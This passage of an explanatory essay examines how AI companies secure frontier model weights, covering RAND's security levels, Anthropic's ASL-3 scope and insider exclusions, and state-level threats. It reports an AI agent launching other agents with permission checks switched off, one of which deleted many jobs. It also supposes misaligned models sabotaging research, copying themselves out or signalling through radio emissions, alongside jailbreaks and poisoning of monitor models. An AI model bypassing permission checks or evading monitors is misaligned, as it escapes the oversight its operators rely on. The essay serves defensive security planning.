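| Protect people who report wrongdoing | Executives and the legal department |

The first of these could shut safety staff out of projects, as OpenAI's tents may have done. RAND's level 2 version is informal, so a team lead can count the safety researchers who examine a project among the people who need to know about it.

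Training data needs particular care because a model may repeat what it has learned. If a company trains its internal assistant on design documents from every project, any employee who asks the right question may get an answer from a project they can't open. The company can largely avoid this by having the assistant look up documents on request instead, using only the permissions of the person asking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list coding assistants with broad access among the emerging ways for insights to leak. The assistant's owner can test for the problem in an afternoon by logging in as a new employee and asking about a project that employee shouldn't be able to see.

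## What a full company security programme adds

If twenty systems hold copies of the weights and a small group persuades five owners to restrict access, a thief can still try the other fifteen. A company whose executives want better security can order the same restriction on all twenty. It can also pay for measures that no single owner could afford, and keep people on duty to respond to alarms.

### RAND's 262 controls

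RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) is one plan for such a programme. It proposes 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders, adapted from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A control is a single requirement, such as locking an account after several failed logins.

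The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. Security teams and auditors in many industries already know NIST's catalogue, which should make the list easier to adopt than one written from scratch. An employee who asks a system's owner for one of these controls can also point to a recognised standard instead of a personal opinion.

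A company would have to introduce about five controls a week to finish in a year, or about ten a week to finish in six months. If each control took one person a month, including the time spent getting other people to agree, Shlegeris's ten employees would need 26 months, provided they did nothing else and nobody refused. RAND's summary doesn't divide the controls by whose consent they need, so we can't tell from the total how much of SL3 a small group could introduce.

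Keeping 262 controls working is a separate job. If each works 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or three will be broken on an average day, and all 262 will work on only 7 per cent of days. A broken control may not matter much if another covers the same route, but somebody still has to find it. An auditor who tests 25 of the 262 when three are broken has a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one. Testing 100 raises the chance to 77 per cent. A company therefore has to keep paying for checks after the first year.

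### Seventeen measures and who must agree to them

Anthropic (2026) gives a shorter list that is easier to sort, with 17 security measures from its plans of October 2024. The plans were non-binding, and many of the measures were already in place. The table groups the measures by the lowest level of consent a company would need to start each one. The grouping is a judgement and will differ between companies.

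| Who could let it start | Anthropic's planned measures |
|---|---|
| One system's owner, with the security team | Temporary, approved access to weights; research tools that don't expose the weights; alarms on access to critical files; decoys, including fake weights; a list of installed software; records of where software packages came from; checks of cloud settings |
| The IT or security department, with a company-wide mandate | Approved software only, on every employee's computer; automatic updates, with restricted access for computers that fall behind; scans of all outside code; a central store for security logs; a security review of every infrastructure change; computers bought from vetted manufacturers |
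| Executives | Clearance levels and an insider threat programme; an Executive Risk Council to oversee security; outside attack tests and an in-house security team; regular searches of offices for intruders and listening devices |

Seven of the 17 measures could start with one owner's consent, and most of these are cheap ones that a small group would choose anyway. But Anthropic planned them for the whole company. A company can put fake snapshots wherever a thief might look, not just on one owner's storage system, and can pay someone to respond to the alarms.

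The searches for listening devices might have seemed excessive in 2024. Two years later OpenAI found the recorder behind its conference room television.

### The attackers that ASL-3 is meant to stop

Anthropic's programme is the best-documented case of a company carrying out such a plan. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 Security Standard in May 2025, for the release of Claude Opus 4, before it had determined whether the model needed that much protection. It preferred to test and improve the measures before they became necessary. The programme has more than 100 controls, which cover every stage of a theft: getting in, moving between systems, and copying the files out.

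Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks at the time, defines which attackers the standard covers.

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks on unknown flaws |
| Terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams | |
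| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | State programmes that target Anthropic specifically |
| Employees who can't get access to systems that process weights | Employees who have that access or can request it, and insiders working for a state |

To meet the standard, Anthropic had to map the likely attacks, build controls against them, lay traps for intruders, and plan audits. The audits were to include independent checks of its threat assessment, tests of a sample of controls, and attacks by well-known outside experts. Anthropic expected all this to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. In a company of 2,000, that would be 100 to 200 people, ten to twenty times as many as Shlegeris imagined.

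The policy also set consequences for failing to meet the standard. If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic could provide neither the full standard nor an adequate temporary substitute, the company would delete the weights and pause training of any model at least as capable until the standard was in place. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the company had met the standard. A group of worried engineers can't threaten to delete a model, so their requests have less influence.

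### The insiders it leaves out

Until 14 May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, which took effect that day, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic described this as a minor revision to a footnote.

The footnote defines sophistication by access, regardless of skill. A "basic" insider has neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process model weights. A "sophisticated" insider has permanent access or can request temporary access. So a newly hired researcher who can request a day's access counts as more sophisticated than an expert hacker in the sales department. The change therefore removed the employees best placed to steal the weights.

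Anthropic gives its reasons in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The company wrote the standard mainly for a scenario in which a model helps people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That scenario involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which Anthropic thought was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets round a model's restrictions) than from theft. It added that the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of theft did not significantly affect the risk. In a second scenario, about models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher, the main danger is sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require theft.

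Anyone on the internet can attempt a jailbreak, while only a few people can steal the weights, so the argument about jailbreaks is reasonable up to a point. Having few possible thieves makes a theft less likely, but it doesn't reduce the harm a theft could do. If a thief published the files, everyone with suitable hardware would have a model without safeguards, which is what Anthropic was worried about. In the earlier example with invented figures, 50 people with access produced a 4.9 per cent chance of trouble each year, and few companies would ignore that risk to their most valuable property. An employee may be much more likely to sell the weights quietly than to publish them, but Anthropic didn't make that argument.

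An employee who proposes that their company copy Anthropic's ASL-3 should know that it does not commit a company to stopping theft by colleagues who have access to the weights. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so a company can meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. Some of Anthropic's controls do make theft harder for people with access, and the company said it would strengthen its protections against them.

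### Do a cloud company's staff count as insiders?

Anthropic runs Claude in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also develop AI models of their own. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that this arrangement probably broke the company's own policy. Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, the forum where he published the post. His argument goes like this:

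1. ASL-3 is supposed to protect against corporate espionage teams.
2. Claude is available in many of the three companies' cloud regions, so their ordinary data centres probably hold its weights.
3. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, an espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights, since few data centres have the hardware protections that would prevent it.
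5. None of the policy's exclusions applies. A cloud company's staff are not Anthropic's insiders, and the attack would need neither a state's backing nor an unknown software flaw.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys its models, with no exceptions for cloud providers. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Habryka says Clinton then wrote to him that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern.

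Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said the policy didn't cover the attack Habryka described. He read "insider" to include anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them, and cited a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency. He also doubted that the three companies have teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft with AI at its current level. His main concern was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he thought stopping most opportunistic attackers was enough to address that threat.

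Habryka objected that this applied the word too broadly. The footnote refers to access to *systems that process* the weights, and a data centre technician can physically reach those systems. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others who had read the policy expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that he had meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves, most of whom work at Anthropic. He had asked colleagues why the footnote used the broader wording, but still didn't know.

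That clarification narrows the definition of a sophisticated insider, which leaves Anthropic with more to defend against. If only people with authorised access are sophisticated insiders, a technician without it is still within the standard's scope, and Anthropic has to be highly protected against that technician. Karnofsky accepted this. His impression was that the company had that protection, though he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

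Habryka seems to have the better argument about the wording. The policy lists "internal employees" among the attackers and deals with partners' sites in a separate paragraph, so a reader would be unlikely to guess that "insider" included another company's staff. Karnofsky has the stronger case on how likely the attack is. Even Habryka gave only about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three would consider a theft worth attempting within a year, and he compared the scandal that would follow to Volkswagen's over faked emissions tests. Neither claims to be a security specialist.

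The public record shows what the policy says and that two Anthropic employees explained it differently at first, but it isn't enough to determine whether a cloud company could copy the weights. That depends on who can log in to the machines, whether the weights are encrypted in memory, who keeps the access logs, and what the contracts allow Anthropic to inspect. Anthropic has good reason not to publish most of this, because it would help a thief. An independent auditor could examine it in private and publish only the conclusion.

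Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer definition of an insider in the next version. The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and does not define the term. Anthropic had by then rewritten the policy to rely less on detailed lists of controls.

### What Anthropic commits to now

Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but its commitments above that level have changed more. Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4, a new standard meant to stop theft by states, for a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. Version 3.4 recommends a comparable level of protection, roughly RAND's SL4, for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following that recommendation alone. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its protections while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

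*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. The new version still promises a delay, but in narrower situations, such as when Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's plans for better security are now mostly in a public roadmap, whose goals the company says "are not hard commitments". A roadmap goal is weaker than a rule that stops a training run, but it still gives an employee a reason to ask an executive why the work is late.

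Version 3.4 includes a plan for what Anthropic calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company would collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees and by models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's second regular risk report, describes an incident earlier in 2026 that showed how far the company still was from this state. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the company was neither logging nor monitoring that employee's use of AI. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

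Anthropic learned about the unmonitored agents only because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass, though its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all activity on sensitive clusters. Anthropic had a large security team, and its executives had publicly committed to security. A company with indifferent leaders is likely to have more such gaps and less chance of learning about them.

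OpenAI's published framework, mentioned earlier, is likewise a company's description of its own controls.

### Have outsiders checked?

The August risk report names ten controls on Anthropic's weights. Besides the egress limits, two-party approval, hardware keys and approved-software rules that earlier sections covered, they include:

- authorisation of each device
- limits on where staff may store data in the cloud
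- a fresh login every hour for powerful cloud accounts
- separation of the network into segments
- central monitoring for unusual activity
- a rule that rejects powerful commands from unapproved locations.

Six of the ten controls come with caveats that Anthropic has blacked out, and it doesn't say which six. Any one control therefore probably has a weakness or exception that the public can't see. Blacking out the caveats is sensible because they would tell a thief where to start, but it also means outsiders can't judge whether the egress limit, for instance, covers every cluster.

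Anthropic promises to share the complete report, including the parts missing from the public version, with at least 200 employees. It also gives staff several ways to report violations of the policy, anonymously if they prefer, and says it protects them from retaliation. The employees who see the complete report are well placed to notice if the public version is misleading, though they would be criticising their own employer.

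Independent review is much more limited. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that matters to a judgement of the overall risk. The company's officers, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee it, decide whether the second condition applies. The Trust can also request a review at any time, but had not done so when The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* appeared.

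If a review does take place, the rules are fairly strict. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, they see almost everything, and they may publish their disagreements. In a separate yearly review, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. That third party could confirm that every report came out on time, without testing any security measures.

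The most useful outside test on record was of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI use. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The result is little evidence of how secure the weights themselves are, but it suggests that an outside tester can find vulnerabilities in a few weeks that a company's own staff have missed.

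Nearly everything the public knows about how well these companies protect their weights comes from the companies themselves. Some of it is unflattering, which makes it more believable. Anthropic admitted to errors in its security processes while developing its Mythos Preview model, and said that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. The August report says that neither Anthropic nor any other frontier developer meets the bar of stopping sophisticated insiders and states with new attack methods. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the disclosures moderately reassuring, assuming the company had not silently left out the worst.

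### The parts that need money or authority

**Round-the-clock response.** A year has 8,760 hours, and an employee who works 40 hours a week for 44 weeks covers 1,760 of them. Keeping one analyst on duty at all times therefore takes five people, and keeping two takes ten, which would be everyone in Shlegeris's group. Constant cover allows a faster response, and so a higher bandwidth cap, which is more convenient for everyone else. A team that needs three days to stop the theft of a one-terabyte model is limited to the 31 megabits per second calculated earlier. A team that can cut the connection within an hour could in theory allow 2.2 gigabits per second, about 70 times as much. In practice it would want a large safety margin, but researchers would still notice the difference.

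**Outside attack tests** require money to pay the attackers and written authorisation from someone senior, since breaking into a company's systems is otherwise a crime. The people who run those systems also have to spend weeks fixing what the attackers find. A small group can list places to test, but it can't order another team to make the repairs.

**Vetting.** Engineers can't and shouldn't run background checks on their colleagues. The personnel and legal departments have to decide what the law allows, whom to check and how often. Contractors make this harder. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people who rated Anthropic's models for outside suppliers used the models without the filters that block dangerous biology. Only the suppliers had vetted them. A later search of the saved conversations found no evidence of worrying misuse. In April 2026 some contractors, possibly from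 the same suppliers, exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the weights.

**Redesigned clusters.** Separating the weights from everything else is least disruptive before a company buys the machines, because moving them later interrupts research and customer service. That decision involves the people who approve the buildings. In April 2026, Anthropic began two ambitious security research projects, which its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* calls "moonshot R&D". Meanwhile, the company keeps adding computing power from several providers whose security is uneven, which gives attackers more places to try. Engineers can object to a cheap new cluster that doesn't meet the security standard, but it takes an executive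 to refuse it until it does.

**Partner contracts.** Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that, after security incidents in outside testers' environments, the company made requests of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with some protections reduced. A partner can ignore a request more easily than a contract. A contract with a cloud provider could state which of the provider's staff may log in to machines that hold weights, give the developer a copy of the access logs, allow surprise inspections, and set a deadline for reporting a break-in. These terms would also answer much of what Habryka and Karnofsky were arguing about. Executives and lawyers have the most power to get these terms before they sign, because they can still choose another provider.

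## What it takes to stop a state

A company that met RAND's SL3 would be prepared for criminal groups and most dishonest employees. A state that badly wants a model can use the same methods and some that criminals rarely have. It might threaten an engineer's parents, use a software flaw that nobody else has found, or tamper with a chip before the company buys it. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for SL5 with this attacker in mind, and ten employees could do almost none of what it contains. But some of the cheap measures still make a state's work harder.

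### A thousand people with years to spend

The draft assumes RAND's strongest class of attacker, which is 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. Their expertise is years ahead of anything public, and they can use infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades.

Over four years, $1 billion comes to $250,000 per person per year, which might do little more than cover salaries and equipment. The operation gains more from what the state already has. RAND points out that states develop tools once and use them many times, so each attack costs them far less than it would cost someone starting from nothing. A company therefore can't count on the price of an unknown web browser flaw, say $500,000, to deter an attacker who already has one.

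RAND collected a few public figures on the scale of state hacking. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, the Washington Post reported, and a director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Neither figure shows how many people a state would assign to attack a single AI company, and RAND notes that even the most advanced states rarely mount operations of the top class. But many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of such attacks never become public, so a count of known cases would be too low.

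The expected target is a company close to fully automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such a company's best model would be worth more as a researcher than as a product for customers, which would give rival states strong reasons to steal it or sabotage the work. Keeping the model internal would also remove one obstacle to strict security, because a model used only by the company's own staff doesn't need an internet connection.

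### What the draft requires

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues contains 43 controls in ten families from NIST's catalogue. RAND proposed 262 for SL3, a less demanding level. The draft has fewer because it so far covers only the measures that take years to prepare. A company would also need most of the controls in existing government standards for high-security systems.

| Area | Main requirements | Why it takes years |
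|---|---|---|
| Network | No connection to outside networks, and a physical cap on data leaving the machines that hold the weights | The company has to reorganise how it trains and studies models |
| Buildings | Sealed rooms built to US intelligence standards, with shielding against stray radio signals | Design and construction |
| Chips | Memory that the host computer can't read, encrypted links between chips, protection against tampering | Manufacturers must include these features before they finalise a design |
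| Workforce | Five levels of vetting, and two fully vetted people present in the most sensitive areas | The company needs a vetting programme and perhaps the government's help |
| Suppliers and data | Inspection of hardware, and screening of all outside data for hidden attacks | Alternative suppliers may not exist, and reliable screening doesn't yet |

**The network.** The draft places the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves" inside the isolated network. All work that needs the weights, including training, fine-tuning and interpretability research, happens there, and only tested, signed code may run. Each enclave stays in one building and may not connect directly to another. Staff who need to move more data than the cap allows must carry it on encrypted drives. These limits could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, or at least force companies to do it very differently.

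The draft doesn't set a figure for the cap, but by the formula for transfer times, a cap of about 51 kilobits per second would make stealing a one-terabyte model take five years. That is slightly slower than a dial-up modem from the late 1990s, but it still lets out roughly a thousand words of text every second. If a thief could shrink the model to a quarter of its size, however, the theft would take only 15 months. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave. The model could also send out only the plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside the enclave would carry out.

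**The buildings.** Computers give off faint radio signals, and someone with the right equipment can sometimes use them to work out what a machine is processing. The draft therefore requires the enclaves to use shielded racks that weaken the signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might be able to vary these signals deliberately to send messages out. The rooms may have no wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. Entrances have two interlocking doors so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. When an alarm goes off, guards must respond within five minutes if sensitive material is out in the open, or within 15 if it is locked away.

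A server's main processor normally controls much of what happens to the AI chips inside it, so an attacker who takes over the server may be able to read the chips' memory. Under the draft, a chip must be able to block the server's access, and must do so before decrypting any data. Thiergart and colleagues found that current chips fall short. For example, some of the protections in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's processor, and commercial designs don't try to withstand physical attack. Someone could also get data out by combining several permitted operations that are each harmless alone.

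**The workforce.** All employees fill in a disclosure form modelled on the questionnaire for American security clearances. The company interviews people in the two highest levels and their references. It repeats the vetting every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Employees report foreign contacts from the third level up, give notice of travel from the fourth, and at the fifth accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

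Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether this would be enough against a state, because a private company can use only the records it may lawfully obtain. They ask whether the government would have to share information or create new legal powers. They also doubt whether companies could monitor staff so closely under California and Illinois law. It is also unclear whether a company's certification of its own buildings would mean much.

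**Incoming data.** Training a model requires enormous amounts of outside data. A state could hide examples in it that later cause the model to misbehave, or corrupt a smaller model the company uses to monitor the larger one. Under the draft, all outside data stays in a separate holding area until software has checked it, and people review what the software flags. But Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available detection isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers. Even a company that met the whole standard would therefore be better protected against theft than against sabotage.

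### Buying the option early

The SL5 Task Force, which produced the draft, is a non-profit project founded in March 2025. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the project's goal as letting American AI companies activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to do so. According to the draft, activation should take six months, and the option should exist by 2028 or 2029.

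The idea is to pay early for the parts that take a long time to obtain, and to put up with the inconvenient parts only when a model needs them. Suppose a secure building and suitable chips take three years to obtain. If the company orders them when it first has a model worth protecting from a state, the model will be exposed for those three years. If it orders them three years earlier, the model will be exposed only during the six months of activation, and the company can shorten that period by starting the switch before training ends.

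The timetable is tight. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and the date by which they hope to have the option ready is no earlier than that. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that on the current path SL5 will probably arrive after companies have automated AI research. MATS, a research training programme, reports that the SL5 team is building mock data centres to test the designs, in coordination with frontier companies.

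The heads of security at these companies have the information they need, but the companies may not have decided to spend the money. The draft acknowledges contributions from Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, though this doesn't mean that they endorse it.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on model weights, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that companies won't make that decision unaided. Nevo's first reason is that a company suffers only part of the harm from a successful attack. If a foreign state plants a hidden weakness for use in a future war, for instance, the company's peacetime profits don't change. The second is the competitive pressure that Ladish described.

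Nevo adds that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority state operation. The proposed solution is a set of highly secure data centres that would cost tens of billions of dollars. The American government would own them and public-private partnerships would run them, like the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The first sites would be small pilots that run finished models but don't train large new ones. They could also house a model in an emergency, if a company discovered after training that it needed much more protection. The Task Force is more hopeful about what companies can do themselves, but it too expects that some parts may need the state.

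### What the cheap measures do against a state

According to RAND's 2024 scores, even a routine operation by a leading state has a better than 60 per cent chance of getting closer to the weights by bribing staff, planting a device on the premises, or attacking outside code that the company builds on. The experts' answers varied especially widely on spies, physical access and suppliers, so the scores show that all these routes deserve attention but are not reliable enough to rank them.

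The next table sets the measures from earlier sections against five ways a state might attack. "Harder" means the attacker needs more time, people or luck.

| Cheap measure | Coerced or planted staff | Unknown software flaws | Tampered hardware | Physical access | Compromised suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short access list with expiring access | Harder: fewer people to approach | No effect if the flaw bypasses the login | No effect | No effect | Harder: fewer supplier accounts |
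| Second approval | Harder: needs an accomplice or a plausible task | No effect if the approval system has the flaw | No effect | No effect | Harder to use a supplier's stolen login |
| Tools in place of raw files | Harder: most staff can't copy the weights | Little effect, since the tools may have flaws too | No effect | No effect | Harder for suppliers who only need to use a model |
| Egress limit | Harder: a slow transfer or a smuggled drive | Harder, unless the gateway has the flaw | Harder, unless someone tampered with the gateway | No effect on a stolen drive | Harder, but only inside the company's own network |
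| Access logs and decoys | May expose unusual copying | May expose an intruder who looks around | Little effect | Little effect | May expose unusual copying |
| Hardware keys and short-lived credentials | No effect on someone who cooperates | Little effect | No effect | Harder to use a stolen laptop | Harder to use leaked passwords |
| Reviewed and signed code | Harder: the change has to fool a reviewer | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops unapproved programs, but not a tampered one that staff approved |

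None of the seven measures fully closes any of the five routes.

A state can coerce staff or plant its own. Cutting the access list from 1,000 people to 20 leaves it fewer people to target, but it needs only one of them, or two if every request requires approval. It can also take its time. An agent who gets a job through the normal hiring process and works well for two years will have real tasks that require the weights, and colleagues will approve the requests because they make sense.

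**Unknown software flaws.** The access list, the approval system and the egress gateway are all software, so a state may know of a flaw in any of them. The draft deals with this partly by requiring connections between secure sites to pass through at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. It also requires hardware to enforce the cap on outgoing data. A small group can apply the first idea on a smaller scale by keeping the logs on a different product from the one that controls access.

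The cheap measures are weakest against tampered hardware and physical access. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives someone full remote control of the device it is plugged into. A modified chip is harder to make, but an engineer can't remove it by changing a setting. The egress limit still helps if the tampered machine has to send the weights out over the network.

A company can reduce its exposure to compromised suppliers by rewriting the most important outside code itself, which is one of the controls in the draft. This takes engineers' time and also creates risks. Thousands of companies use a popular public program, and between them they find many of its flaws. A program with one user may have more undiscovered flaws, and one of the extra engineers hired to write it could be working for the attacker.

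The egress limit helps against more of these routes than the other measures do because it acts near the end of a theft, after the attacker has got in. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a state can try five independent routes, each with a 30 per cent chance of delivering the weights. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 per cent. Closing one route completely lowers this only to 76 per cent, while halving the chance on all five lowers it to 56 per cent, which is still far from safe. A small group that worries about states should therefore prefer a measure that makes every theft harder to one that perfects the defence of a single route.

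### Would this much security slow research?

The security needed to stop a state would almost certainly slow research. Researchers would have to wait for approval to run experiments, use new tools and take results out. Some experiments would become impossible. Researchers would know less about what other teams had found, and some of the best might leave for a company with fewer restrictions.

Even short delays can slow work a lot. Suppose a researcher tries an idea, looks at the result and adjusts it, and each attempt takes an hour. She makes eight attempts in an eight-hour day. If every change to her code has to wait two hours for testing and a signature, she makes two or three.

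Safety research may suffer more than other research. Much of it involves trying out training methods on the newest model, looking for conditions under which the model misbehaves, and searching for gaps in the systems that monitor it. This work goes best when many people have broad access to the model, which strict security has to prevent. Researchers have little theory that would let them study an older model and be confident that the results apply to the newest one. The draft's rule against interactive coding in the enclaves would be especially awkward for interpretability researchers, who often decide what to look at next based on what they have just seen.

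Nevo replies that developing the tools for SL5 doesn't in itself slow AI progress, since a company can leave them unused until it needs them. This is mostly right about buildings and chips but less convincing about people, because the engineers who design an enclave can't spend the same hours on research. Leaving the tools unused also only postpones the main drawback of SL5. The company would switch on the restrictions when it was close to automating its research and probably in its greatest hurry, which is also when safety researchers would most need access to the model.

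Another answer is to design the network so that the strictest rules apply only to systems that hold the most capable models' weights, as Thiergart and colleagues do. Elsewhere on the isolated network, researchers and AI systems can quickly write and run experimental code in closed environments. A safety researcher who needs only a model's answers could work there, while one who needs the weights could work inside the enclave if the company had already built and signed the necessary tools. Nobody has yet shown how well this works with a real research programme, and Thiergart and colleagues ask for evidence.

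Many people who expect a large slowdown still support the measures. They reason that a company building something capable of extreme harm should accept slower research. The slowdown is easier to defend if competitors accept it too. If one company slows down alone, it may lose its lead to another with worse security, and a state can then steal the leading model from there. The objection is therefore more persuasive as a reason for common rules than as a reason to do nothing. An employee can use it more immediately, to argue that somebody should adapt safety researchers' tools to restricted access before an emergency, while there is still time to find out what breaks.

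### When AI does the attacking

RAND's scale measures attackers mainly by people, time and money, and AI changes how much an attacker can do with each. An OC3 crime syndicate has ten experienced professionals. If AI agents let each of them do the work of ten, the syndicate will have about as much labour as the 100 people RAND assumes for a routine state operation. It still won't have a state's other resources, such as spies abroad, access to telephone networks and the power to threaten people's families with prison. So AI is likely to spread states' technical abilities much faster than these other resources.

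The intrusion at OpenAI by Hacktron's researchers took little enough money and time to fit OC2, RAND's class for a single professional with up to $10,000. But the three researchers were skilled, the money they spent on AI models doesn't include their own labour, and they didn't reach any weights. The intrusion is evidence that a small budget goes further than it did when RAND's experts gave their scores in 2024, not that any amateur could do the same.

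Tests on simulated networks can't show how a model would do against a frontier company. A simulated network may have known weaknesses, no staff on duty, and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real company may notice the first failed login and disconnect the machine. But a real company also has thousands of employees to deceive and dozens of suppliers to attack, which simulations usually leave out. Scores on simulated attacks are therefore better evidence of a model's technical skill, and of how quickly that skill is growing, than of the chance that it could steal a particular company's weights.

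Defenders also have AI, and OpenAI's code red showed how many flaws agents can fix in a short time. But Nevo expects attackers to benefit first. An attacker can use a new tool on existing flaws the day it appears, while a company has to evaluate it, approve it, coordinate between teams and install it on important systems. Shortening that process improves security against every class of attacker, but an indifferent company will probably be among the slowest to get through it.

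Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned model as a kind of insider, which might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. The Hugging Face incident showed that agents can attack without anyone ordering them to. Thiergart and colleagues think that defences against states would cover much of this threat, though vetting and locked doors don't help. The first draft has no measures specifically for such a model.

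### Is partial security worth having?

People who favor the cheaper measures argue mainly that, even if a state can still get the weights, these measures keep out weaker attackers and delay strong ones.

How many thieves get a model matters, as well as whether any do. A state that steals a dangerous model has its own reasons to keep it away from terrorists and will probably guard its copy, perhaps better than the company did, whereas a criminal may sell it to anyone. Delaying a theft also has some value, because a model that takes two years to steal may be outdated by then, and the company has two years to notice the attempt.

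For example, suppose that 25 criminal groups and five states want a model. Each group has a 5 per cent chance of stealing it in a year, each state has a 40 per cent chance, and all the attempts are independent. Cheap measures reduce these chances to 1 and 30 per cent. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Without the measures | With the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of criminal groups that steal the model | 1.25 | 0.25 |
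| Expected number of states that steal it | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Chance that at least one attacker steals it | 98% | 87% |

Partial security greatly reduces the number of people who get the model, especially criminals, but a company that has done a lot of work will still probably lose the model to a state. Much of the disagreement about partial security is over whether that reduction matters more than the risk of a single theft by a state, which some people think would be a disaster.

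The critics also argue that a small group working hard on cheap measures could make the expensive ones less likely. Executives who hear that the weights now have two-party approval, egress limits and decoys may conclude that the problem is solved. They then have less reason to pay for buildings and chips that take years to build, and regulators may relax too.

False assurance does happen. After Snowden, the National Security Agency recorded its reduction of privileged users as complete while the number kept rising. Companies also sometimes settle for modest security. Nevo wrote in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, although SL2 isn't meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders. But neither case shows that small improvements removed the pressure for larger ones. DeepMind's plan could equally reflect competition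 or a different view of the danger.

It is also hard to see where the pressure to prepare for a state would have come from without partial measures. At OpenAI, years of warnings didn't persuade executives to prepare for one, even though the company had little partial security, and it took an incident to move engineers to security. An indifferent company that refuses cheap measures is unlikely to buy expensive ones. The critics have a stronger case at a company whose leaders are already considering a large investment, because a cheap substitute might tempt them away from it.

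The measures seem worth having as long as nobody oversells them. The simplest way to prevent overselling is to record, next to each measure, which attackers it is meant to stop and which routes it leaves open. The entry for an egress limit on a research cluster might read: "This slows theft over the network by criminals and insiders. It does not stop a state, and it does not prevent theft of a drive or of a copy held by a partner." If the security team repeats that wording whenever it reports to executives, the executives can still decide against spending more, but they will know which attackers that decision leaves unaddressed.
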